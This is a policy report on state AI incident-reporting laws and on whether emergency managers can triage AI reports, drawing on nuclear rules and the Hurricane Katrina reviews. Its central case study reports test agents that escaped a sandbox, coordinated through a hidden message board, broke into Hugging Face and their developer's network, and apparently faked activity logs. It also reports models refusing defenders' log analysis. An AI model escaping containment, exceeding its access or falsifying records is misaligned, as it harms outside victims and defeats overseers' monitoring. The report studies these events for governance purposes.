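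Developers would also classify their own incidents. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most dangers first and have the least incentive to report them. Nuclear companies also classify their own emergencies and have commercial reasons to play them down, but the NRC approves their action levels in advance, keeps inspectors at the plants, and can shut down a reactor. The three state AI laws give the agencies that receive reports no comparable powers, and AI developers have no operating licence that could be revoked.

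Self-classification can fail even when everyone is honest, as it did on the first morning at Three Mile Island, when staff misread their instruments. It would therefore help if hospitals, cloud computing companies, the technical agency and others could also raise the level. A developer should also face no penalty for declaring a level that turns out to be too high. International aviation rules bar accident investigators from apportioning blame, and Gomez and colleagues think this has been essential to getting enough reports. It would be harder to promise the same to a developer that expects to be sued.

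The objection about geography may be the hardest to answer. A nuclear plant does not move, so its owner knows years ahead which counties to call. One AI model can cause harm in many places at once, and each local authority may see only a small part of the harm. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. A faulty or hijacked AI agent with as many users could spread harm just as widely, and it could keep acting after the first failures.

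Part of the answer is to count related incidents together. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to treat several small computer failures within six months as one major incident if they share a cause and their combined effects are large enough. This only works if someone can see all the incidents. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend working out who can observe what at each stage of an incident before deciding where to put the triggers. For an AI model with customers in every state, that probably means a national technical desk that takes one call from the developer and passes the information to every state that needs it. Without the desk, an engineer handling a Level 3 incident at night would have to guess which states' duty officers to call. The desk would have partners, because federal plans for cyber incidents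 already divide roles between several agencies.

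## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the reporting laws

In July 2026, six months after California's reporting law took effect, a swarm of AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, whose website many people use to share AI models and data. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face had no connection to them. The attack was the first real test of a reporting channel run by emergency managers, and Cal OES apparently learned of it from the companies' public statements.

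### How a hacking test reached another company

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent has to break into a piece of software and find an answer hidden inside. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability. It ran the agents in a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other.

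Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages, escaped the test environment, and searched online for answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Most of these agents already had the right answer but believed the grader would reject it. The grader would have accepted it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

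Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the agents; they advise that the test doesn't have to stop |
| 5 July | An internal service has failed under the agents' activity; OpenAI finds unauthorised changes to it and takes it offline |
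| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and rebuild their message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, starting on a Saturday |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own network |
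| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are probably investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three similar incidents |
| 10 August | California legislators question OpenAI, Anthropic and Cal OES |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

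About 1,200 agents communicated through the message board, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. About 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Even so, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, and nobody was hurt.

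Hugging Face caught the attack itself, using AI that sorts its security alerts. OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. Some of its staff knew about the message board in May and June, but the leaders handling the July outage apparently did not. OpenAI later ran its newer monitoring system on the old records and found that it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

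Most of what is known about how much OpenAI's staff understood at each point still comes from the company itself. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) covered only 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

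OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's deception category could apply.

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director for homeland security, told legislators that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. Neither statement explains why the deception category didn't apply. Legislators asked Snow about thresholds such as deaths and damage, and their briefing paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omitted deception from its summary of the reporting duty. Cal OES may have considered the deception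 category and rejected it, or may not have considered it.

In July, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported and found the answer unclear. A report would be due only if the attack met every part of the deception category.

One legal condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. The agents evaded restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but Arnold and Llerena thought they might just have been using every means available. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR has since found that agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes deception easier to argue, but someone would still have to show that the agents faked the logs to get past OpenAI's controls or monitoring.

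The deception must also fall outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exempts a test that challenges a model to fool its monitors, but it doesn't exempt all evaluations, although news reports have often described it that way. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, wrongly said that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that its design allowed for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites a model to get around whatever is in its way.

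The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. One Hugging Face engineer noticed that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, which supports OpenAI's case. But OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and accepted that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. It also found that its usual safeguards can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. This result is reassuring about the public version of ChatGPT, but less so about models that OpenAI runs internally without those safeguards.

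So the law probably didn't clearly require a report, but the case for one is stronger than Snow's answer suggests. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said at the same hearing that he couldn't yet classify the incident definitively under the law because the investigation was still going on. Cal OES was therefore more certain than OpenAI that OpenAI had no duty to report. A company in doubt could have sent the half-page report anyway, with very little effort.

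### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru, its cyber threats policy manager, told the hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models got into the systems of real organisations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, although the model's instructions said it had no internet access. The organisations' names were also very similar to the examples in the test. Anthropic halted the testing, told the organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents.

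The deception argument is much weaker here because the models didn't have to break out of anything. Guru added that one of the models wasn't a frontier model, and the three state laws wouldn't cover an incident involving only such a model.

Meta has also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Mission Local, Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't made public. Snow told the hearing that the state knew about the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents from voluntary public disclosures, not mandatory reports. Anthropic's three cases might never have become public if OpenAI had disclosed nothing.

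### Who told whom

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to raise the alarm outside OpenAI. Its 16 July announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), says it had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that sources told Reuters the FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, so it isn't clear when it heard or what it did. The state AI laws place no duty on victims. Hugging Face could have used the Cal OES portal as a member of the public, but there is no sign that it did.

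Less is known about OpenAI's contacts with government. KQED, citing Bloomberg, reports that a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it gives no dates or names. The initial response chapter of OpenAI's technical report describes contacts with Hugging Face, a software supplier and outside experts, but not with any government agency. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI had begun sharing with the American and British AI institutes what it had learned about safe testing. These two technical agencies were therefore getting useful information that no law required OpenAI to share.

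By August, Cal OES was also working with OpenAI and Anthropic on information sharing, according to Snow, and had briefed developers on SB 53 after the incidents. His staff were still writing procedures for handling a serious AI report more than seven months after the law took effect. He listed the FBI, CISA and the Department of Homeland Security among the agencies his staff coordinate with, but he didn't describe any joint work on this attack. When a legislator asked whether any reports had come through the portal, he didn't answer yes or no.

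After the attack, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), who lead a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to ask about its safeguards and the security of its tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, California's Attorney General opened an investigation and Alabama's sent a subpoena. These inquiries may establish who was at fault, but they came too late to help Hugging Face.

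### What a coordinator could have done

Hugging Face's staff needed an AI model to read more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the agents had done. They tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. A phone call might have solved this problem. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers.

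Anthropic already had a programme that gives vetted security teams wider access for this kind of work, and OpenAI had a similar one. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the two companies had connected the attack to OpenAI's models. A coordinator with the right contact at either company might have arranged access on the first day, but only if the coordinator knew such programmes existed. A cybersecurity agency is more likely to know that than an office that handles floods.

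The refusals did Hugging Face little harm. Its analysis took hours instead of days, and using its own computers kept stolen passwords from leaving the company. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the equipment and staff to run a large model at short notice. A county hospital in the same position would probably need the phone call.

The other missed opportunity was to connect the two companies' investigations. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose. That afternoon, a government desk could have called the few companies able to build such an agent and asked whether they were running hacking tests. The answer still mattered, because OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own network from 13 to 19 July and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. They had also used accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI was still notifying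 the owners of affected services on 28 July (OpenAI, 2026).

The call might not have worked. OpenAI's staff read about the attack, contacted Hugging Face the next day, and still didn't suspect their own agents. A direct question from a government official might have made someone check the test logs, but only if it reached a person who knew about the tests.

### The deadlines and the pace of the attack

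The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so California's 15-day deadline is at least five times as long as the whole event. The 24-hour duty would not have applied, because nobody's life was in danger. The 72-hour deadlines in Illinois and New York were not yet in force, but the comparison is still useful. Suppose for the sake of argument that the deception category applied. The due date would then depend on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident, or had reason to believe in it:

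| When the clock starts | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the agents | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, when OpenAI found unauthorised changes to an internal service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

Only the 72-hour deadline could have produced a report before the break-in, and only if it ran from one of the early warnings. California's deadline would have fallen in the middle of the attack at the earliest. If the deadline ran from 20 July, the report would have been due six days before the hearing at which Snow told legislators that the event hadn't met the threshold.

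An early report would have described a test going wrong inside OpenAI, with no victim yet. Cal OES couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the test. The report might still have helped, because somebody fairly senior at OpenAI would have had to read about the message board before signing it. OpenAI has since set itself a much shorter deadline than any of the laws do. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

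The reporting channel failed at the notification stage, so Cal OES never had a report to triage. Snow's August description of the incidents was broadly accurate, but by then he could use the companies' own explanations, so it is weak evidence of how a duty officer would have interpreted a half-page report in June. OpenAI's on-call staff did have to judge the early signs. They could examine the activity directly, and on 27 June they let the test continue.

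## Whether generalists can sort AI incident reports

Cal OES received no report of the July attack, so nobody has yet seen how its staff would judge one. People who want reports to go to a technical agency expect emergency managers to judge them badly. How much that would matter depends on who reads the reports and how many arrive.

### What a reader has to work out

Suppose a developer files this report: "On 3 March, an agent that we use internally to test software kept running after staff cancelled its task. It connected to several outside computers. Staff stopped it that evening." If the developer added a sentence on why the incident qualifies, the report would satisfy California's form.

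If an agent kept downloading files after it was cancelled, the cancel command may never have reached one of the machines, so the agent carried on with an approved job. Or the agent may have started a second copy of itself on a machine that the command didn't cover. The first is a fault and the second is a loss of control, but the incident report would read the same either way. To tell them apart, the reader has to know to ask whether the developer's scheduling software or the agent started the program that kept running.

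The reader also has to judge whether the danger is over. "Stopped it" could mean that an engineer typed a command, or that someone checked the network records and found nothing still running. Even if the agent has stopped, it may have copied passwords that still work. So the reader would want to ask the developer some more questions:

- Which outside computers did the agent reach, and has anyone told their owners?
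- Which passwords and keys could it read, and has the developer replaced them?
- Could the agent have edited the records that the developer is relying on?

None of these requires much knowledge of how AI models work, and a good cybersecurity analyst would think of most of them. For other reports, the reader will need a specialist's help. If a developer writes that a model misled its testers, that means someone who has tested models, and if the model gave a stranger detailed advice about a virus, it means a biologist.

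Generalists already sort emergencies in other fields. Californians make more than 25 million 911 calls a year, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The dispatchers who answer aren't doctors, but they can follow a script that starts with whether the patient is awake and breathing. People who write these scripts can draw on a huge number of past heart attacks to choose questions that separate urgent calls from the rest. A script for AI reports would be based on far fewer incidents, many of them described only by the developer.

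There is also no agreed severity scale to put in the script. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) divide triage into separating false alarms from real incidents and assigning each real incident a severity so that it reaches the right people. They found no standardised way to classify AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare how different companies or countries sort them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, hosts several classification schemes because its editors assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Neither emergency managers nor AI specialists can therefore look up the right severity in a manual.

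Better forms would help both of them. The European Commission's draft form has fields for when an incident started, was detected and ended. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end" could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own form records the day the system returned to normal, which is the less useful date in an emergency. A developer could enter the hour it shut an agent down while programs that the agent had left behind were still locking nurses out. Their suggestion that developers mark each date as known, estimated or unknown is better. An "unknown" end date would be enough reason for a duty officer to call the developer, even if the officer knew little about AI.

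### The staff behind California's portal

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions for Cal OES to carry out SB 53. Three other requests also concerned the state's ability to handle AI incidents:

| Department | Positions | Money in 2026–27 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 | Set up the channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Cal OES | 2 | $717,000 | Write a playbook for sharing information about AI and cybersecurity |
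| Department of Technology | 1 | $360,000 for temporary help or consultants, plus the position | Review SB 53's definitions, assess risks from frontier models and liaise with other departments |
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | Implement SB 53 |

Cal OES has 1,914 positions, of which two would be for SB 53. The governor also proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The two programs are not quite comparable, because California has 58 counties and hundreds of cities but very few frontier developers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI, though there are presumably more now. Two people may be plenty to run a portal for a few companies.

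The job description for the two positions is more worrying than their number, because the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee says they are for setting up the reporting channels and doesn't mention judging the reports. Nobody estimated the cost of Cal OES's part while the bill was moving through the legislature, because the agency got the job so late. The committee put the request for the positions on its list of items it wouldn't discuss, and Assembly Democrats backed it without changes in their *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*.

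Cal OES's clearest request for AI expertise was for the playbook, which a separate law requires. An analysis for the California Legislature included the cost of two staff with "technical AI expertise", but only for a limited term. They could presumably help with a puzzling incident report during that term.

The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026) explains in a later agenda that the new manager at the Department of Technology would be the main contact for Cal OES and the Attorney General. This would give Cal OES someone to call within state government. The department must also assess the risks that frontier models pose to the state and consult academic researchers. However, its work is built around an annual report to the legislature, so the manager may not be reachable at night or on weekends.

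Still, the reports probably go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is much better funded than the two new positions. For 2023–24, Cal OES and three other agencies asked for $28.7 million a year and 17 positions to maintain and expand the centre's work. In March 2026, Christina Curry, then the acting director of Cal OES, told senators that the centre was in real-time contact with federal partners, the intelligence community and "fusion centers", where police and other agencies pool information about threats (CalMatters, *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5*, 2026). She was talking about the conflict with Iran, but the same contacts would be useful if a foreign state stole a model.

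The centre is also gaining AI work. In August, Governor Newsom told agencies to set up an AI Cyber Defense Program there, which will use AI to find weaknesses in networks and respond to attacks (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). Every state agency must also name an AI cybersecurity officer. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, also works at Cal OES.

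In California, the generalist sorting incident reports is more likely to be a cybersecurity analyst. The analyst could ask sensible questions about an AI agent that kept running after its task was cancelled, and could probably tell whether the answers made sense. A report about deception or biology would be much harder for the analyst to assess.

Federal help with ordinary cyberattacks is shrinking. The Trump administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget by about $707 million, or 30%. A national centre that had monitored state and local networks around the clock lost its federal funding in late 2025, and Cal OES now sponsors free membership of it for California's public bodies. The staff who would read an AI incident report may therefore have more other work to do.

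Cal OES's record with technology gives some reason for concern. In 2018, it began asking for money to move the 911 system onto a digital network, and it expected to finish by 2022. It paused the work in late 2024 after dispatch centres reported lost and misrouted calls, and now expects to finish in 2030. Legislative staff complained that earlier updates had understated the problems or left them out. This history is weak evidence about how well Cal OES would triage AI incident reports, because managing four telephone contractors takes very different skills from questioning an AI developer. But it suggests that legislators should ask for more than an assurance that the portal is working.

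Illinois has no record to judge yet, but it may find hiring easier because IEMA-OHS may be able to pay for staff with its fees from developers. California proposed to fund its two positions from the state's general budget, where they would compete with schools and prisons for money.

### Exercises with senior officials in Europe

RAND Europe has tested how officials cope when they have to judge an AI crisis themselves. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that RAND ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI institute Mila. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it.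 In the second half, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the officials could no longer limit the attacks by putting pressure on one company.

Participants struggled with triage from the start. Nobody had agreed beforehand when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Trigger levels agreed in advance, like those for nuclear plants, would have helped. Participants also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

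Both findings support the case for technical expertise, but a third complicates it. According to Shamir and colleagues, national agencies couldn't triage because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were to such attacks. An expert on AI models could not have filled that gap. The urgency of a report depends partly on what the AI system can do and partly on who it could harm. An AI specialist might see a moderately capable agent that has got into a billing company. The same report would look much more urgent to an emergency manager who knew that six hospitals share that company and that two of them have no paper backup.

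The officials also found that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. Emergency managers give out that kind of information during floods.

The exercises can't show how much worse generalists are than specialists at sorting incident reports. The players, at most 60 of them, were senior policymakers, who don't normally read such reports, and no group of AI specialists faced the same scenario for comparison. The exercises do show fairly well that intelligent, senior people lose time when they have neither thresholds nor independent facts.

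Most governments seem to be in a similar position. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

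### How much a better reader is worth

Suppose a hypothetical state gets 300 AI reports a year, six of which need action the same day. A skilled reader catches 90% of the urgent reports and raises a false alarm over 5% of the others, while a weaker reader catches 60% and raises a false alarm over 20%. These rates are invented because nobody has measured how well anyone sorts AI reports. People who know a hazard can still misread reports about it, as federal officials did with early reports of flooding in New Orleans in 2005.

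The table also shows what would happen if the state asked for many more reports and the number of urgent ones stayed the same.

| | Reports passed on as urgent | Urgent reports missed | Share of those passed on that are really urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 reports, skilled reader | About 20 | 0.6 | 1 in 4 |
| 300 reports, weaker reader | About 62 | 2.4 | 1 in 17 |
| 3,000 reports, skilled reader | About 155 | 0.6 | 1 in 29 |
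| 3,000 reports, weaker reader | About 602 | 2.4 | 1 in 167 |

With 300 reports a year, the weaker reader misses about two more emergencies than the skilled one. The weaker reader also raises 59 false alarms, more than one a week, and the people who respond may stop taking them seriously within the year. Sidhu and colleagues warn developers that their automatic monitoring can create the same problem. They suggest merging duplicate alerts and ranking the rest, but forbidding any rule that could hide a severe alert. A state could similarly let its duty officers merge reports about the same event, but require an expert to read any report of stolen weights before anyone closes it.

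An expert who checked the reports that the weaker reader flagged as urgent would throw out most of the false alarms, but would never see the two or three urgent reports that the reader had set aside.

If the state gets only ten reports a year, the duty officer can send every one to an expert without reading past the first line, and the gap between the two readers nearly disappears. The outcome then depends mostly on how quickly the officer forwards each report and how good the expert is.

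Cal OES should probably expect closer to ten reports from developers today. SB 53's harm requirement already excludes most less serious incidents, so almost any report that qualifies deserves an expert's attention the same day. But members of the public can also use the portal, and they could file any number of reports about problems that aren't critical safety incidents, such as a rude chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues found little research on how to help people without technical knowledge file useful reports.

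If a state lowers the reporting threshold to include near misses and thefts that haven't hurt anyone, it will get many more harmless reports. Each urgent report will also matter more, because it may be the only warning anyone outside the company gets. Misreading a report may do little harm to the response if patients have already died, since the hospital and the police know that something is wrong. Skilled triage therefore matters more as the threshold falls, and it matters least under the current California and Illinois laws.

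### Experts on call

An emergency agency could argue that it can consult outside AI experts instead of employing them. The Institute for Law & AI asks for something similar when it says that Cal OES and the Attorney General need "access to specialised expertise". A duty officer may not recognise which reports need an expert, but a state with a few hundred reports could send every one to an expert.

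Cost is a poor reason not to have experts sort a few hundred reports. If each report took an expert two hours, including a call to the developer, 300 reports would take 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. At $300 an hour, the $360,000 that the Department of Technology requested for temporary help with other work would pay for 1,200 hours. Experts would rarely be needed at night, because a developer has 72 hours or 15 days to file a report and will usually have a lawyer send it during the working day.

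Finding the right person is harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them, or did until recently. The state would need experts with no stake in the developer concerned, and would have to settle their contracts and confidentiality terms beforehand. Experts would also be scarce in a large incident. If an agent spread through hospitals in 20 states, the developer, the hospitals and 20 governors' offices might all call the same few dozen specialists at once. A contract could require an expert to answer California first, but that would only shift the shortage to another state.

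The expert would also need someone at the developer to question, because most of a specialist's advantage would come from that conversation. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers, and only about half indicated that the company had a dedicated system for responding to and investigating incidents. Illinois's rule that large developers must name three contacts would help, as long as at least one of them could reach the engineers.

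AI models could also do some of the reading, as they did for Hugging Face in July. A model could compare a new report with every earlier one in seconds. Using a model from a different company than the one filing the report would be sensible. A model could learn little from a half-page report, but it could draft good questions for the duty officer to ask.

On-call experts would stop being enough somewhere between 300 and 3,000 reports. Reading 3,000 reports at two hours each would take 6,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. The agency would then need its own specialists, or less capable readers would have to filter the reports and would miss some urgent ones. If the legislature adopts the wider reporting that Governor Newsom recommended in November, California should plan to hire before the first reports arrive, because an incident could be over before a new reader is trained.

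## What the Hurricane Katrina reviews found

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. It killed at least 1,330 people, and when the levees failed, water covered about 80% of New Orleans. Emergency managers routinely handle floods, and planners had studied and rehearsed a New Orleans flood perhaps more than any other American catastrophe. Katrina is therefore a test of how well emergency agencies sort reports and coordinate when they know the hazard.

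Three official reviews followed. A House select committee published *A Failure of Initiative* on 15 February 2006, and the White House published *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* on 23 February. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs finished *A Nation Still Unprepared* that spring.

### The levee reports

The Homeland Security Operations Center in Washington was responsible for gathering reports and telling the White House and the secretary of homeland security what was happening. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which also contains FEMA. The table shows how news of the levee breaches spread, with times given in New Orleans local time. Most of the table comes from *Lack of Situational Awareness*, a chapter of the Senate report.

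| Time | Report | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8:14 a.m. | The National Weather Service's New Orleans office reports a breach at the Industrial Canal | The public; the operations centre apparently missed it |
| 9:00 a.m. | A DHS adviser in New Orleans reports people trapped in attics | Operations centre |
| 10:41 a.m. | A transport security briefing repeats the weather service's breach report | Operations centre |
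| 10:51 a.m. | FEMA's only official in the city passes on a fire department report of a 20-foot breach at the 17th Street Canal | FEMA headquarters, which apparently didn't forward it |
| 12:51 p.m. | The Coast Guard reports a breach | Operations centre |
| 4:00 p.m. | The weather service's regional headquarters reports two breaches | Operations centre, though its leaders apparently didn't notice |
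| 5:00 p.m. | The operations centre states that preliminary reports indicate no breach | DHS leaders and the White House |
| About 7:00 p.m. | The FEMA official, Marty Bahamonde, describes the breach and the flooding after a helicopter flight | FEMA's director, Michael Brown |
| 9:30 p.m. | The operations centre issues a report on Bahamonde's flight | The White House, at 11:02 p.m. |
| Tuesday, 5:00 a.m. | The operations centre's regular report confirms the breaches | DHS leaders and the White House |

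Almost 21 hours passed between the weather service's warning and the confirmation. The House committee counted 11 hours between Bahamonde's account and the White House's acceptance of it, but the committee seems to have mixed two time zones, and ten and a half hours is closer. Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, went to bed on Monday believing the levees had held.

The operations centre had plenty of evidence. Its Tuesday report copied passages word for word from the weather service's 4 p.m. report, which the centre had received on Monday afternoon. So some of the information it treated as confirmation on Tuesday was 13 hours old.

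Part of the problem was that nobody was assigned to look for information. The centre made plans for monitoring events like the Super Bowl, but its director, Matthew Broderick, told Senate investigators that it had none for Katrina. He and his deputy didn't know that two DHS advisers were sending reports from Louisiana. The weather service's parent agency had a desk in the centre, but Broderick didn't know whether anyone was monitoring the local weather offices. Staff at the Pentagon's desk there did forward the 4 p.m. report to their own superiors at 5:25 p.m.

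A mistaken statement by Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, was also influential. When a White House official asked about the levees at an 11 a.m. video conference, she replied, "I think we have not breached the levee," but added that this could change. Senate investigators found no other report that day that the levees had held, and no record that she corrected her statement. Television pictures of people drinking in the streets of New Orleans also reassured Broderick, even though his staff distrusted the alarming news coverage.

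Part of the difficulty was technical. The White House review found that observers confused the terms overtopping and breach, and often couldn't tell the two apart by sight. Overtopping, in which water flows over the top of a levee, stops when the water level drops, but flow through a breach continues until the water inside is as high as the water outside. Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, said the White House hadn't taken Bahamonde's account as confirmation because it was "just Marty's observation". Bahamonde worked in public affairs and wasn't an engineer, but he testified that he was certain.

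Officials were also used to reports of flooding during hurricanes, and DHS witnesses called Monday's reports "typical" and "expected". The regular reports were slow because FEMA's staff had to submit their information five hours before each one came out. Urgent news went out separately by email, which officials trusted less. Chertoff didn't use email, and nobody at the centre made sure he heard the news another way. Brown didn't call him either, because he thought it "would have wasted my time".

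This is strong evidence that an emergency agency can fail at triage inside its own field. It partly supports the case for sending AI reports to technical agencies, because the weather service had the right answer about two hours after landfall. But the operations centre received that answer several times, without effect. A specialist desk at Cal OES could fail in the same way unless someone were required to phone decision-makers with its findings.

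The reviews disagree on how much harm the delay did. Rapuano said earlier confirmation "would not have changed anything", because search and rescue was already under way. The House committee thought earlier confirmation could have brought the evacuation forward. The first federal decision to get buses came on Tuesday, when Phil Parr, a FEMA official at the Superdome stadium, saw the water arriving and realised that everyone sheltering there would have to leave. Acting on Monday's reports might have saved most of a day. FEMA could have saved more time by placing buses outside the region before the storm, as the House committee also argued, and it needed only the forecast to do that.

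Sending someone to check a report didn't always produce an accurate account. Thousands of people gathered at the city's Convention Center, but staff at the operations centre at first confused the building with the Superdome. When a radio reporter asked Chertoff about the crowd on Thursday, Chertoff said the reporter might be hearing a rumour. Broderick sent an officer there that day, who reported about a thousand people, with food and water. Broderick sent him back on Friday, and he reported thousands of stranded people. Broderick thought the officer had misjudged the building's size on his first visit.

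### Several federal commands

Federal and state leaders in Louisiana took two weeks to reach the basic stages of unified command. They agreed on joint priorities on 11 September and produced their first joint action plan on 14 September, 16 days after landfall, according to *Failures in National Response Plan*, the Senate report's chapter on command.

Colonel Jeff Smith, who led the state's side, told the House committee that there were "literally three separate Federal commands":

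- **The federal coordinating officer** worked beside Smith and was the only one of the three who could commit federal money.
- **The principal federal official** represented the secretary of homeland security. The National Response Plan, which DHS had issued that January, created this post to lead the federal response but gave it no authority over the coordinating officer.
- **General Honoré's military task force** took requests directly from local officials.

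Admiral Thad Allen, who replaced Brown as principal federal official, directed operations from New Orleans despite the limits of the post. About three weeks later, the government also made him coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama so that he could spend money. This removed one source of confusion but disrupted the response in Mississippi, where the existing coordinating officer, Bill Carwile, already had a working unified command. Carwile resigned after the change.

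The plans for evacuating the Superdome show how the confusion could cause delays. Parr and the Louisiana National Guard worked through most of Tuesday night on a plan to fly everyone out by helicopter, which they expected to take 30 hours. On Wednesday morning, the Guard's commander told them to stop planning because Honoré would take charge. Governor Blanco had asked for the military's help without FEMA's knowledge. Parr estimated that the change delayed the evacuation by 24 hours, though he was comparing Honoré's plan with his own untested one.

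Working outside the agreed structure wasn't always harmful. William Lokey, the coordinating officer in Louisiana, complained that Honoré bypassed him but also praised Honoré for "doing what had to be done to get things moving".

Some of the trouble arose simply because people couldn't talk to each other. The storm knocked out almost three million phone lines and 1,477 mobile phone towers. For nearly 48 hours, the mayor of New Orleans had no reliable contact with anyone outside the hotel he was working from. Conference calls between the state and its parishes stopped on Monday and didn't resume for 11 days. FEMA had a mobile command truck, but it was too big to get into the flooded city.

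### Plans that nobody had practised

The National Response Plan ran to more than 400 pages. DHS tested it in one large exercise before Katrina, in April 2005, and found confusion at every level of government about who was supposed to do what. Officials did little to fix this in the four months before the storm.

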